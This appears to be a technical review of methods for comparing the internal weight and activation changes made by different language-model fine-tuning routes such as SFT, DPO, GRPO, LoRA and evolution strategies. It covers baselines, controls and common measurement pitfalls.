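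Altaf mainly studies the rank of updates, which also needs a baseline. If rank is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest, the SFT update on Qwen has 97% of full rank and a random matrix has 99.6%, so the update looks almost like noise. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, is 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. The two measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Its strongest direction accounts for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for noise, but reaching 90% takes over half of the directions. The top-16 overlaps therefore describe only the strongest part of each update.

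Two updates can have similar spectra but different directions. On Qwen, a second run changed the stable rank of an update by at most 0.0014, which is small compared with the values for the SFT update (0.097) and noise (0.436). But the directions of the two runs overlapped by only about 0.3.

### Rescaling a score between its two baselines

A simple way to use both baselines is to measure how far a score lies between them:

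$$\text{rescaled overlap} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{same-recipe overlap} - \text{chance}}$$

This gives 0 for random subspaces and 1 for two routes that are as similar as repeats of one route. For SFT and Wikipedia training, with the SFT repeats as the baseline, the results are

$$\text{Qwen: } \frac{0.22 - 0.04}{0.32 - 0.04} \approx 0.64 \qquad\qquad \text{SmolLM2: } \frac{0.13 - 0.02}{0.51 - 0.02} \approx 0.22$$

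These two figures are calculated from Altaf's rounded averages and do not appear in the paper. The raw score is 1.7 times as high on Qwen as on SmolLM2. Rescaling raises that ratio to almost three, because SmolLM2's repeated runs agree with each other more than Qwen's do.

The choice of repeats can change the rescaled score. SFT and code overlap by 0.12 on SmolLM2, which rescales to 0.20 with the SFT repeats and 0.31 with the code repeats. Reporting both rescaled scores is safest. If a single number is necessary, dividing by the geometric mean of the two denominators is a reasonable compromise, and gives 0.25 here.

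Same-recipe overlap is not a strict upper limit either. Altaf also trained a longer code run, with as many steps as SFT and about 2.6 times as many code tokens as the original code run. Its overlap with the original run was 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2, higher than the overlap between two code runs of equal length. Longer training may give more stable directions, or the two runs may have had more training files in common. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from one pair of runs per recipe. Altaf's confidence intervals, typically about ±0.01, describe variation between layers, not training runs.

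The same rescaling works for CKA, with a same-recipe baseline like the one Ding and colleagues used as their detection threshold.

### Shared directions that do not encode the task

Even a rescaled overlap near 1 does not show that the shared directions are related to what the fine-tuning methods taught. Altaf tested this by training the Qwen SFT model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time (74% in a repeat run), and the control did so 51% of the time, about chance.

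The updates from DPO and the control overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two real DPO runs. The rescaled score for DPO and the control was 0.96, although only the DPO model had learned the preferences.

One possible explanation is that subspace overlap ignores sign. At the start of training, swapping the answers in a pair reverses its DPO gradient. Suppose each of the 10,000 pairs pushes the weights by 10 units along a direction $p$, forwards or backwards at random, and by 0.05 units along $q$, always towards the preferred style. The random pushes along $p$ add up to about $10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}000$ units in either run. The pushes along $q$ add up to 500 units with the real labels and about 5 with half of them swapped. The strongest direction in both updates is therefore $p$, although only $q$ reflects the preference. Altaf did not test this explanation.

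The comparison slightly favours the control, because it shares every prompt, every answer and half of the labels with the first DPO run. The second DPO run used a different sample of pairs. Real preferences could therefore have added some overlap between the two DPO runs, while shared text added a similar amount between the first DPO run and the control. Comparing the first DPO run with a swapped control trained on the second run's sample would separate these effects. The result also comes from one small model that learned the preferences only moderately well.

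Training on scrambled text is a similar control for SFT. Scrambled text contains little to learn except how often each word occurs, yet on Qwen its update overlaps the SFT update by 0.17, compared with 0.22 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Most of the overlap between SFT and Wikipedia training could therefore come from a generic change such as adjusting to word frequencies. On SmolLM2, the updates from scrambled and ordinary Wikipedia text overlap more than those from ordinary Wikipedia text and code, which also suggests that vocabulary matters.

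### Why LoRA runs with the same starting matrix look alike

Part of a LoRA update $BA$ comes from random initialisation. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the standard version, in which $A$ starts with random entries $A_0$ and $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged before training.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. Since $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero too, and the first step changes only $B$. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate $\eta$, the update after that step is

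$$\Delta W_1 = -\eta\, G A_0^\top A_0$$

Every row of this matrix is a combination of the rows of $A_0$, whatever $G$ is. Two runs with the same $A_0$ therefore have identical read subspaces, with an overlap of 1, even if they train on unrelated data. If their $A_0$'s are different and random, the subspaces overlap only by chance, even if the runs train on the same data in the same order. With a LoRA rank of 16 and 4,096 inputs, that chance overlap is about 0.004.

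$A$ begins to move at the second step, but its gradient is then proportional to $\eta$, so its change is proportional to $\eta^2$. The read subspace therefore stays close to that of $A_0$ for a while. The argument is weaker for Adam, which rescales small gradients, but experiments show the same pattern. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji trained LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarisation. The two $A$ matrices were very similar when the runs shared a seed, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even if the task was the same. $A$ also barely changed during training. Earlier work had interpreted the similar $A$ matrices as shared knowledge.

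The pattern depends on which matrix starts at zero. When *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reversed the usual initialization, with $A$ starting at zero and $B$ at random values, the difference between the two matrices' similarity scores also reversed.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the updates of 500 LoRA models, trained on different tasks from Mistral-7B, mostly lie in 16 or fewer shared directions per layer. Interpreting a result like this requires knowing whether the models started from the same initial LoRA matrix $A_0$. If they did, rank-16 updates would share about 16 read directions early in training even if the tasks had nothing in common.

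Different starting matrices cause the opposite error. Suppose two runs have exactly the same gradient but independent $A_0$'s. Multiplying $G$ by $A_0^\top A_0$ acts roughly like projecting it onto $r$ random dimensions out of $m$, where $r$ is the LoRA rank. Each projection keeps about $r/m$ of the squared size of $G$, and the inner product between the two projections is about $(r/m)^2$ of it. The cosine between the updates is therefore only

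$$\frac{(r/m)^2}{r/m} = \frac{r}{m}$$

*Mostly Reading* (2026) uses this formula as a reference for LoRA models that each learned a different document. The formula gives 0.0018, and the mean cosine over 11,175 pairs was 0.0066. The similarities were tiny but still related to content. When the paper ranked the models by the distance between their updates, on average 71% of a model's six nearest neighbours came from its own subject area, compared with 16% expected by chance.

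*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares seeds at several levels, using 15 LoRA runs of one recipe for predicting brain recordings. The mean cosine between the runs' weight updates was 0.026. Agreement was 0.15 for changes in the output of a single module and 0.74 to 0.82 for changes in the final layer, while changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. The paper recommends comparing LoRA models by their activations. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) argues that the weight distance between seeds is not a valid noise floor for LoRA, since nearly perpendicular updates can do the same job.

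The objection applies to the whole update and to the read side, but less to the write side. After the first step, the columns of $B$ are $r$ random combinations of the columns of $G$. If a few directions dominate those columns, most random combinations will include them, so different seeds can have similar write subspaces. This fits Nikolich and colleagues' finding that a new seed mostly changed the read side. A same-recipe baseline for LoRA is therefore most useful when computed on the write side or on $\Delta H$.

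The baseline also has to match the comparison. If routes A and B both start from $A_0$, the repeat of route A should also start from $A_0$ and change only the data order or sample. Otherwise, two models trained with different losses can look more alike than two trained with the same loss.

### Learning rate, update size and training length

Fine-tuning methods usually differ in more than their loss. DPO runs, for example, often use a lower learning rate than SFT, and the learning rate affects the direction of the update as well as its size. Nikolich and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55. A difference between SFT at one learning rate and DPO at another may therefore have little to do with their losses.

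Matching the amount of training is also difficult. Altaf matched tokens, but Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 steps while SFT took about 1,840. The code update on Qwen was correspondingly smaller, with a Frobenius norm of 6.3 compared with 10.4 for SFT. Training on code for as many steps as SFT raised the norm to 10.1 but required far more text. Altaf concludes that no single control can match both tokens and steps.

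*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) shows that comparing updates of different sizes can be very misleading. The paper measures leverage, which is how much an update changes a model's next-token probabilities divided by how much a random weight change of the same size does. For the released Olmo-3 models, leverage was about 5.5 for SFT and between 3,300 and 6,200 for DPO. These figures make SFT and DPO look like very different kinds of edit, but SFT had moved the weights by about 15% of their size, while DPO stages typically move them by less than 0.1%.

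Shiromani then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with both methods and compared the updates when they were the same size, about 0.1% of the weights. DPO's leverage was now only two to four times SFT's. In these runs, leverage fell as the updates grew, so update size strongly affected the measurement. Update size probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the released models, because Shiromani found that the DPO recipe's loss and batch size also matter. Saving checkpoints throughout training lets researchers compare routes both at equal update size and at equal numbers of steps.

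For scores on whole weights or whole activations, a useful baseline is the base model plus a random update of the same size. Altaf used this baseline to test a claim that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed effective rank by 0.13%, and random updates of the same size changed it by about 0.5%. The random updates also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A small change in effective rank therefore doesn't show that post-training is superficial, since an update can hardly change effective rank and still remove most of the model's accuracy.

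Comparison with a random update can also show that training changed a model more than the size of its update would suggest. *Reuse or Relearn?* scored how well the dominant subspaces of the pretrained attention matrices survived. The average score was 0.39 after fine-tuning and 0.67 after a random update of the same size.

### Shared data and shared tasks

Two fine-tuning methods that train on the same examples may make similar internal changes because of the examples rather than the losses. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate the effects of data and task. They trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, varied the share of training data each pair had in common from 0% to 100%, and measured similarity mainly with CKA.

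They made images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit, then varied the task by changing only the labels. In the pair with the least task overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In intermediate pairs, for example, one learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. In the pair with the most overlap, both learned shape, digit and colour.

More shared data and more shared tasks were each associated with higher similarity, and sharing both had the strongest effect. However, the number of classes also rose from about 10 to 800 as the tasks became more alike. A model that must distinguish 800 classes has to represent almost everything in the image, which could by itself make two models similar. These models were also trained from scratch, so the effects may differ in size for fine-tuned copies of one base model.

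Researchers comparing fine-tuning methods can vary the data and the loss separately. With two losses and two samples of prompts, they can compare runs that share only the loss, only the data, or neither. If SFT and GRPO overlap by 0.3 when trained on the same answers but by 0.1 when trained on different ones, the shared answers account for most of the similarity. Nikolich and colleagues attribute the agreement between their SFT and offline reinforcement-learning updates partly to shared answers.

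### Rounding and mistaken parentage

Numerical precision can change an update before anyone measures it. Many training setups store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so any change smaller than about 0.00006 is rounded away. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000005, a weight of 0.02 stays the same even after 1,000 steps in the same direction. The usual solution is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision (fp32) and use bf16 only for the computation.

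Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without a master copy of the weights and found that 90% to 91% of the weights did not change at this learning rate, and 99% did not change at a rate ten times lower. In Altaf's first round of runs, 77% to 98% of the weights also did not change. Altaf discarded those runs and trained again with fp32 weights.

Rounding may also create similarity. Only weights with small values can move, and two runs from the same base have the same small weights, so their updates will be concentrated in the same places. One test, adapted from a baseline that Shiromani uses for leverage, keeps the size of every entry in an update but randomises its sign. If two updates still overlap more than chance after this, part of their overlap comes from where the changes are rather than what they do.

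Released models can have the same problem if developers publish them in bf16. In Altaf's analysis of OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% of those in the reinforcement-learning update were exactly zero. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement-learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

A more basic error is to subtract the wrong base model. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B does not descend from the main release of the base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00. Its parent was a separately published checkpoint from a later stage of pretraining, whose weights had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model's. The mistake was not visible in the spectrum, since stable rank was 0.077 with the wrong base and 0.080 with the right one.

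For overlap, the wrong base would be disastrous. If $W_P$ is the true parent of models A and B and $W_X$ is an unrelated model, then

$$W_A - W_X = (W_A - W_P) + (W_P - W_X)$$

and the same holds for B. The last term is identical for both models and much larger than either edit, so the overlap would be close to 1 whatever the two routes had done.

A milder version of this error occurs with models trained in several stages. Suppose A and B are DPO and GRPO versions of the same SFT model. Subtracting the pretrained model from each leaves the SFT update in both differences. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights and the DPO update was 0.4%, so the shared SFT update would hide almost everything the later stages did. Comparing those stages requires subtracting the SFT model instead.

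### Runs and checks for a sound comparison

For two training routes A and B, a sound comparison includes:

1. At least two runs of each route with different seeds, and preferably three or more, since two runs give only one estimate of same-recipe overlap.
2. Runs of A and B on the same data, and runs of each on a second sample.
3. A control with the same training procedure but nothing relevant to learn, such as swapped labels for DPO, scrambled text for SFT or random rewards for GRPO.
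4. For LoRA, one set of runs with a shared $A_0$ and another with different ones, with the read and write sides reported separately.
5. At least one comparison at equal learning rates, and saved checkpoints so that the updates can be compared at equal size and equal numbers of steps.
6. Random subspaces for every matrix shape, and a random update of the same size for any score on whole weights or activations.
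7. Training with fp32 master weights, followed by a count of the weights that did not change.
8. The cosine between each model's weights and those of its supposed parent. Altaf found 0.99 or higher for ordinary instruction-tuned models, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for mathematics and coding models with much more additional training, so a low value calls for a check of the model's history.

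## What comparisons of training routes have found

Most published comparisons of training routes change several things at once, such as the loss, the data and the learning rate. Nikolich and colleagues come closest to changing only the loss. They trained copies of one model on answers from a single pool, using a different loss for each of six copies. Pairs of the resulting changes to the model ranged from almost identical to almost perpendicular.

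### Six losses on one pool of answers

Nikolich and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which already followed instructions and solved mathematics problems well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote four worked solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The researchers trained one LoRA model per loss, all from the same initial LoRA matrices, and compared the models after 1,000 steps.

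SFT, rejection sampling, offline GRPO and RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) differ only in how they weight right and wrong answers. RIFT makes the weight a linear function of the reward. DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) ignores the reward and multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%. This down-weights unlikely tokens most, although the paper describes it as down-weighting confident ones. The sixth loss was DPO.

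The table compares each update with the SFT update. The two middle columns give the mean absolute cosine between the strongest directions of each matrix.

| Compared with SFT | Whole update | Write direction | Read direction | Median smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 | 18.5° |
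| DFT | 0.57 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 | 26.7° |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 | 54.6° |
| SFT with another seed | 0.07–0.36 | 0.99 | 0.07 | |

SFT, rejection sampling and RIFT changed the model's weights in almost the same way. The cosine similarities between their updates stay above 0.95 in nearly every layer, and the updates have similar Frobenius norms, from 2.82 to 3.04. One likely reason is that wrong solutions resemble right ones. Both come from the same teacher in the same format, and a wrong solution may have only one faulty step in twenty, so removing the wrong ones changes little of what the model learns. Nikolich and colleagues suggest that if RIFT beats SFT after the same number of training steps, the cause is a larger effective step size, and a longer SFT run should match it.

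Offline GRPO differs more, perhaps because it lowers the probability of wrong answers and gives more weight to problems with mixed results. If all four answers to a problem are right, each gets a weight of 0.1, while a right answer among three wrong ones gets 0.85.

The last row of the table is a baseline comparing two SFT runs that differ only in their seed. At the lowest learning rate, their updates had a cosine of only 0.07, lower than that between SFT and DFT with a shared seed. The two SFT runs differed almost entirely on the read side, where LoRA's random starting matrix matters most. When one direction dominates each update, the cosine between two updates is roughly the product of their write and read cosines, which here is 0.99 × 0.07 ≈ 0.07. The same product is 0.79 for offline GRPO, 0.62 for DFT and 0.07 for DPO, close to the measured 0.74, 0.57 and 0.06.

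DPO and a second SFT seed have similarly low cosines with SFT, but for different reasons. The second seed writes the same direction from different inputs, while DPO mostly writes different directions. On the write side, rejection sampling and RIFT match SFT almost as well as the second SFT seed does, and the other three losses do not. This baseline comes from SFT seeds, and DPO's write directions may vary more between seeds.

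Nikolich and colleagues also report the orthogonal fraction of the offline GRPO update, which is the length of the part perpendicular to the SFT update divided by the length of the whole. With a single direction and a cosine of $c$, it equals $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so a cosine of 0.74 gives 0.67. The part along the SFT direction has 0.74 of the length, so the two fractions add up to more than 1, and 0.67 does not mean that two thirds of the update is new. The squared lengths add up to 1, and by that measure 55% of the update lies along the SFT direction and 45% is perpendicular to it. The orthogonal fraction rises from about 0.55 in the middle layers to between 0.79 and 0.86 in the last five.

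Besides its loss, DPO differed from the other methods in its learning rate and amount of data. Its learning rate was 0.0000005, a tenth of theirs, because training diverged at higher rates. It had about 1,800 pairs of answers, compared with about 75,000 single answers for the other methods. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps cover less than half of the 75,000 answers but go through the DPO pairs about 18 times.

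The learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. SFT updates at learning rates ten times apart had a cosine of 0.55, far above DPO's 0.06. The tenfold change in learning rate also changed the size of the SFT update by only a factor of three, whereas the DPO update was 13 times smaller than SFT's. The rest of the difference could come from the loss, or from the choice and repetition of the 1,800 pairs. An SFT run on only the preferred answers from those pairs, at DPO's learning rate, would help separate these two explanations.

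### Which models moved

The summary of the work for the ICML conference calls DPO the only method that is "meaningfully more accurate" and most offline reinforcement learning for reasoning "SFT in disguise". This is true of DPO relative to the other five losses, but the untuned model gives a different picture. The paper's later set of runs has these accuracies:

| Model | GSM8K, 1,319 problems | AIME 2026, 30 problems |
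|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% | 6.7% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| DPO | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |

On GSM8K, the DPO model solved about three more problems than the untuned model, and the SFT model solved about 84 fewer. DPO's advantage over SFT therefore comes almost entirely from SFT making the model worse. AIME, a harder mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, which is too few to rank the methods. The DPO model solved 9 of them in an earlier set of runs and 4 in this one.

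The CKA results have the same ambiguity. Nikolich and colleagues computed CKA on whole activations for 100 GSM8K prompts. CKA between SFT and RIFT was above 0.99 at every layer, and CKA between offline GRPO and either of them was about 0.85 at the last layer. DPO's CKA with offline GRPO and with DFT was about 0.93 in the early layers, then fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. In a smaller replication on Llama-3.2-3B, it fell to about 0.62.

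A CKA of 0.45 shows that two models differ, but not which of them changed from the untuned model. The DPO model's smaller update and unchanged accuracy suggest that the other models changed more. On the AIME problems they solved, the DPO model's answers had a median length of 5,100 characters and the SFT model's had 1,100. This may mean that the SFT model learned a shorter style from the teacher while the DPO model kept the original one. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small update can have a large effect on activations. Measuring CKA between each model and the untuned one would show which changed more.

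Using a small number of prompts biases the score upward, so it can't explain such a low score, but a few prompts with extreme activations could. Repeating the calculation without those prompts would be an easy check.

A more basic problem is that no method taught the model anything measurable on GSM8K, so these results are a poor basis for judging whether different methods teach a skill in the same way. SFT and its relatives lowered accuracy, while DPO and online GRPO left it about the same. Perpendicular edits are less surprising when one damaged the model and the other preserved its ability.

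### Whether a barrier separates DPO from the other methods

Linear mode connectivity tests whether two models can be blended. Researchers measure the loss at points on a straight line between the two models' weights. If the loss stays low, the models lie in one basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises well above a weighted average of the two models' own losses, a barrier separates them.

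Nikolich and colleagues report no barrier between two SFT runs with different seeds: the loss at the midpoint rose by only 0.004. They also place SFT, RIFT and offline GRPO in the same basin. They report a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" between RIFT and DPO, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

The loss rises steadily from 2.25 for RIFT to 8.64 for the DPO model, the last of the three values, never exceeding the higher end, so these numbers do not show a barrier. If the three values are for mixtures with 50%, 75% and 100% of the DPO update, the first is well below the 5.45 that a straight line between the ends would give, and the second is almost exactly at the line's 7.04. The loss also rises steadily from SFT (2.06) to offline GRPO (4.93), and Nikolich and colleagues count those two models as lying in one basin.

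The choice of loss is also a problem. The loss is the cross-entropy of the correct final answer placed directly after the question, with no reasoning in between. A model that normally reasons at length before answering will give an immediate answer a low probability. DPO has the worst loss of the six methods but the best accuracy. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is sensitive to answer length but still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. Measuring accuracy along the interpolation path would be a fairer test.

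### Training on the model's own answers

Nikolich and colleagues ran online GRPO for 600 steps from the same untuned model, and the resulting update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update. They infer that the offline methods resemble each other partly because they train on the same stored answers, and that on-policy training, which samples new answers from the model, removes the resemblance.

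This comparison changes several things at once. The answers come from the model instead of a teacher, and they change during training. The listed learning rate is 0.000001, a fifth of SFT's, although the paper calls the two rates equal when comparing update sizes. The online update is also about ten times smaller than SFT's. Training offline on stored answers from the untuned model would show how much of the difference comes from the source of the answers and how much from regenerating them during training.

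It is also unclear how repeatable the online update is. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, yet the online updates from the two methods had a cosine of −0.16. If such similar methods can produce updates that point slightly away from each other, two runs of online GRPO might also produce different updates. The near-zero cosine between online GRPO and SFT would then be weak evidence that those two methods find different solutions.

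Other evidence does support the idea that the source of the answers matters more than the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four objectives:

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the right ones, so it is an online form of rejection sampling. It behaved like GRPO even though it doesn't learn from wrong answers, while SimPO, an offline method that does, behaved like SFT. This suggests that learning from wrong answers is not the main difference between the methods. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two online methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, had changed the model's output probabilities less and preserved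 more of its other abilities. In a further test, SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL.

These experiments compare each fine-tuned model with its base, not with other fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the changes made by different methods share directions. They do show that the overall size of an internal change is a poor predictor of its effects. In a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from several measures of change. KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the base model's, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in weights 34% to 58%. The same amount of activation change went with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training objective. In language models, KL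 divergence explained 71% of the variation.

### SFT and reinforcement learning, in sequence or separately

When developers run reinforcement learning after SFT, as they often do, the two updates start from different weights. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To isolate the reinforcement-learning stage, they subtracted the SFT model's weights instead of the pretrained model's.

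They then rewrote each update in terms of the pretrained matrix's singular directions. If the pretrained matrix is $W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$, the rewritten update is

$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing connections between read and write directions. The off-diagonal entries connect a read direction to a different write direction. If the matrix is not square, part of the update can lie outside these directions.

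When the two methods were applied in sequence, the reinforcement-learning update was small, between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the combined update. The median cosine between the off-diagonal parts of the reinforcement-learning and SFT updates was close to zero for every series. Qi and colleagues compared these values with those for random updates to matrices of the same shapes. Nine of the 12 values differed significantly from chance, of which six were slightly negative and three slightly positive.

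Qi and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning moving into directions that SFT had not used and sometimes partly reversing SFT. The order of training might also explain it. If SFT has already moved the model as far along its own direction as is useful, further training is unlikely to continue that way. Small negative values could arise if the second stage removes some random variation left by the last steps of the first. Neither effect requires SFT and reinforcement learning to tend towards different solutions from the start.

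Separate runs from the same base model were substantially more aligned. In one pair with controlled data and compute, the SFT and reinforcement-learning updates were nearly identical in direction and size. This pair may not be typical, because the paper's introduction describes the alignment between independent runs as weak. But it still shows that SFT and reinforcement learning don't necessarily make different edits. Qi and colleagues conclude that knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict the geometry of the update, and that data and compute matter more.

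They also added parts of each update back to the base model to see which ones produced the improvement on five mathematics benchmarks. Without the diagonal part, 24 of 25 models scored within 4.3 points of the full model. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It lost 20.3 points and wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

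For reinforcement learning, the off-diagonal part of the edit and the part outside the pretrained directions often each recovered most of the gain on its own. These two parts are exactly perpendicular, so perpendicular edits can produce much the same improvement even when they come from a single training run. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two training routes learned different things.

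### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Evolution strategies (ES) train a model without gradients. At each iteration, ES makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, scores each copy on the task, and moves the original weights towards the noise from the copies that scored well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared ES with online GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, giving both methods the same 200 training examples for each task.

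| Task | Untuned | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |

This experiment, unlike the six-loss one, compares two methods that both improved the model. ES and GRPO raised accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to nearly equal levels, but their updates were nearly orthogonal, and the ES update was 87 times as large as GRPO's.

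Most of the ES update appears to be random noise. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions with little effect on the score, ES takes a random walk. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, $d$ the number of weights, $N$ the number of noisy copies and $T$ the number of iterations. Each step then has a squared length of about $\alpha^2 d/N$, and because random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add up:

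$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \approx \alpha \sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

With the values from the experiment ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$, $T = 100$) and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives an update size of 86.6 for pure noise, close to the 87.3 measured after training on Countdown. After four tasks in sequence, 400 iterations in all, the formula gives 173.2 and the measured size was 173.0.

This makes the cosine between ES and GRPO difficult to interpret. If the ES update contained the entire GRPO update plus unrelated noise, its cosine with GRPO would still be only about 1/87, or 0.011. With 4 billion weights, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.000016, so a cosine of 0.0001 would be six standard deviations above zero. Yet it would mean that ES had moved less than 1% as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO did.

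A better measure is therefore how far ES moved along GRPO's direction, which is the cosine between the two updates multiplied by the size of the ES update. The updates from two ES runs with different seeds should also be nearly orthogonal, because each would be mostly its own noise. Averaging the updates from many ES runs would cancel much of the noise and leave the part that depends on the task.

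ES and GRPO also passed the mode-connectivity test. Hoy and colleagues measured the accuracy of three blends of the two final models and found that it stayed close to, or above, a straight line between the two models' own accuracies. This shows that the edits are compatible, but they could still differ, because a blend contains a reduced amount of each edit, and a random component of an edit can shrink without much effect on the task.

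The noise reduces performance on some other tasks. After all four stages, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But ES gained 2.2 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while GRPO lost 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues also report that 88% of the entries in GRPO's first update were close to zero, compared with 3.8% for ES. Much of this difference comes from the small size of GRPO's update. They counted any change of at most 0.00001 as close to zero, and the root-mean-square change in the GRPO update was about 0.000016. If GRPO's changes were normally distributed around zero with that root-mean-square, about 47% would fall below the threshold. Rounding may also add to the count. Shenfeld and colleagues found that updates in their own reinforcement-learning runs were no longer sparse when they trained in 32-bit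 precision, and performance did not change.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and constant vectors

Training routes can also differ in which parameters they train. According to Qi and colleagues, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can introduce new directions outside the pretrained spectrum. This suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning may change a weight matrix differently even when they produce similar behaviour.

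In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared rank-8 LoRA with a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector per layer to the residual stream. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, mean accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746 with the shift adapter and to 0.745 with LoRA.

LoRA and the shift adapter also learned to solve mostly the same problems. Of the problems that one method newly solved, the other newly solved 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two seeds of the same method agreed on 82% to 85%, so the two methods' outputs were about as similar as those of repeat runs.

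The two methods' edits were less similar. On the tasks, the cosine between their mean activation differences was 0.64, while a LoRA with random weights had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained shift. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French or as a pirate, the cosine between the two methods was 0.53. It rose to 0.69 when each layer was weighted by how far the methods moved it, so some of the difference between the methods came from layers that hardly changed.

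Gröger and colleagues also tested how precise the direction must be by rotating the trained shift vectors and measuring the nine behaviours again. The vectors kept at least 90% of their effect up to a rotation of 34° and half of it up to 50°. LoRA works fully even though its mean change is 46° to 58° away from the original vectors, so it probably uses something that the rotated vectors lack, such as changes that depend on the prompt.

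For LoRA, the mean shift made up 83% of the squared size of $\Delta H$ on the tasks. CKA and subspace overlap on centred differences would therefore cover only the remaining 17%. The mean shift was also important for performance, since replacing everything LoRA adds at each matrix with one constant vector kept 85% of its gain in accuracy.

However, some of this uniformity does not come from training. Each prompt's change had a cosine of 0.91 with LoRA's mean change, but the figure was 0.84 for a LoRA with random weights. Activations from different prompts tend to have a large common component, which would make almost any linear update produce similar outputs across prompts.

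Full fine-tuning had nearly the same statistics as LoRA. Its shifts on individual prompts had a cosine of 0.90 with their mean, and the mean shift accounted for 81% of their squared size. These figures measure how uniform each method's edit is across prompts and don't compare the directions of the two edits. If each method shifted every prompt uniformly, the two would have the same statistics even if their directions were perpendicular to each other.

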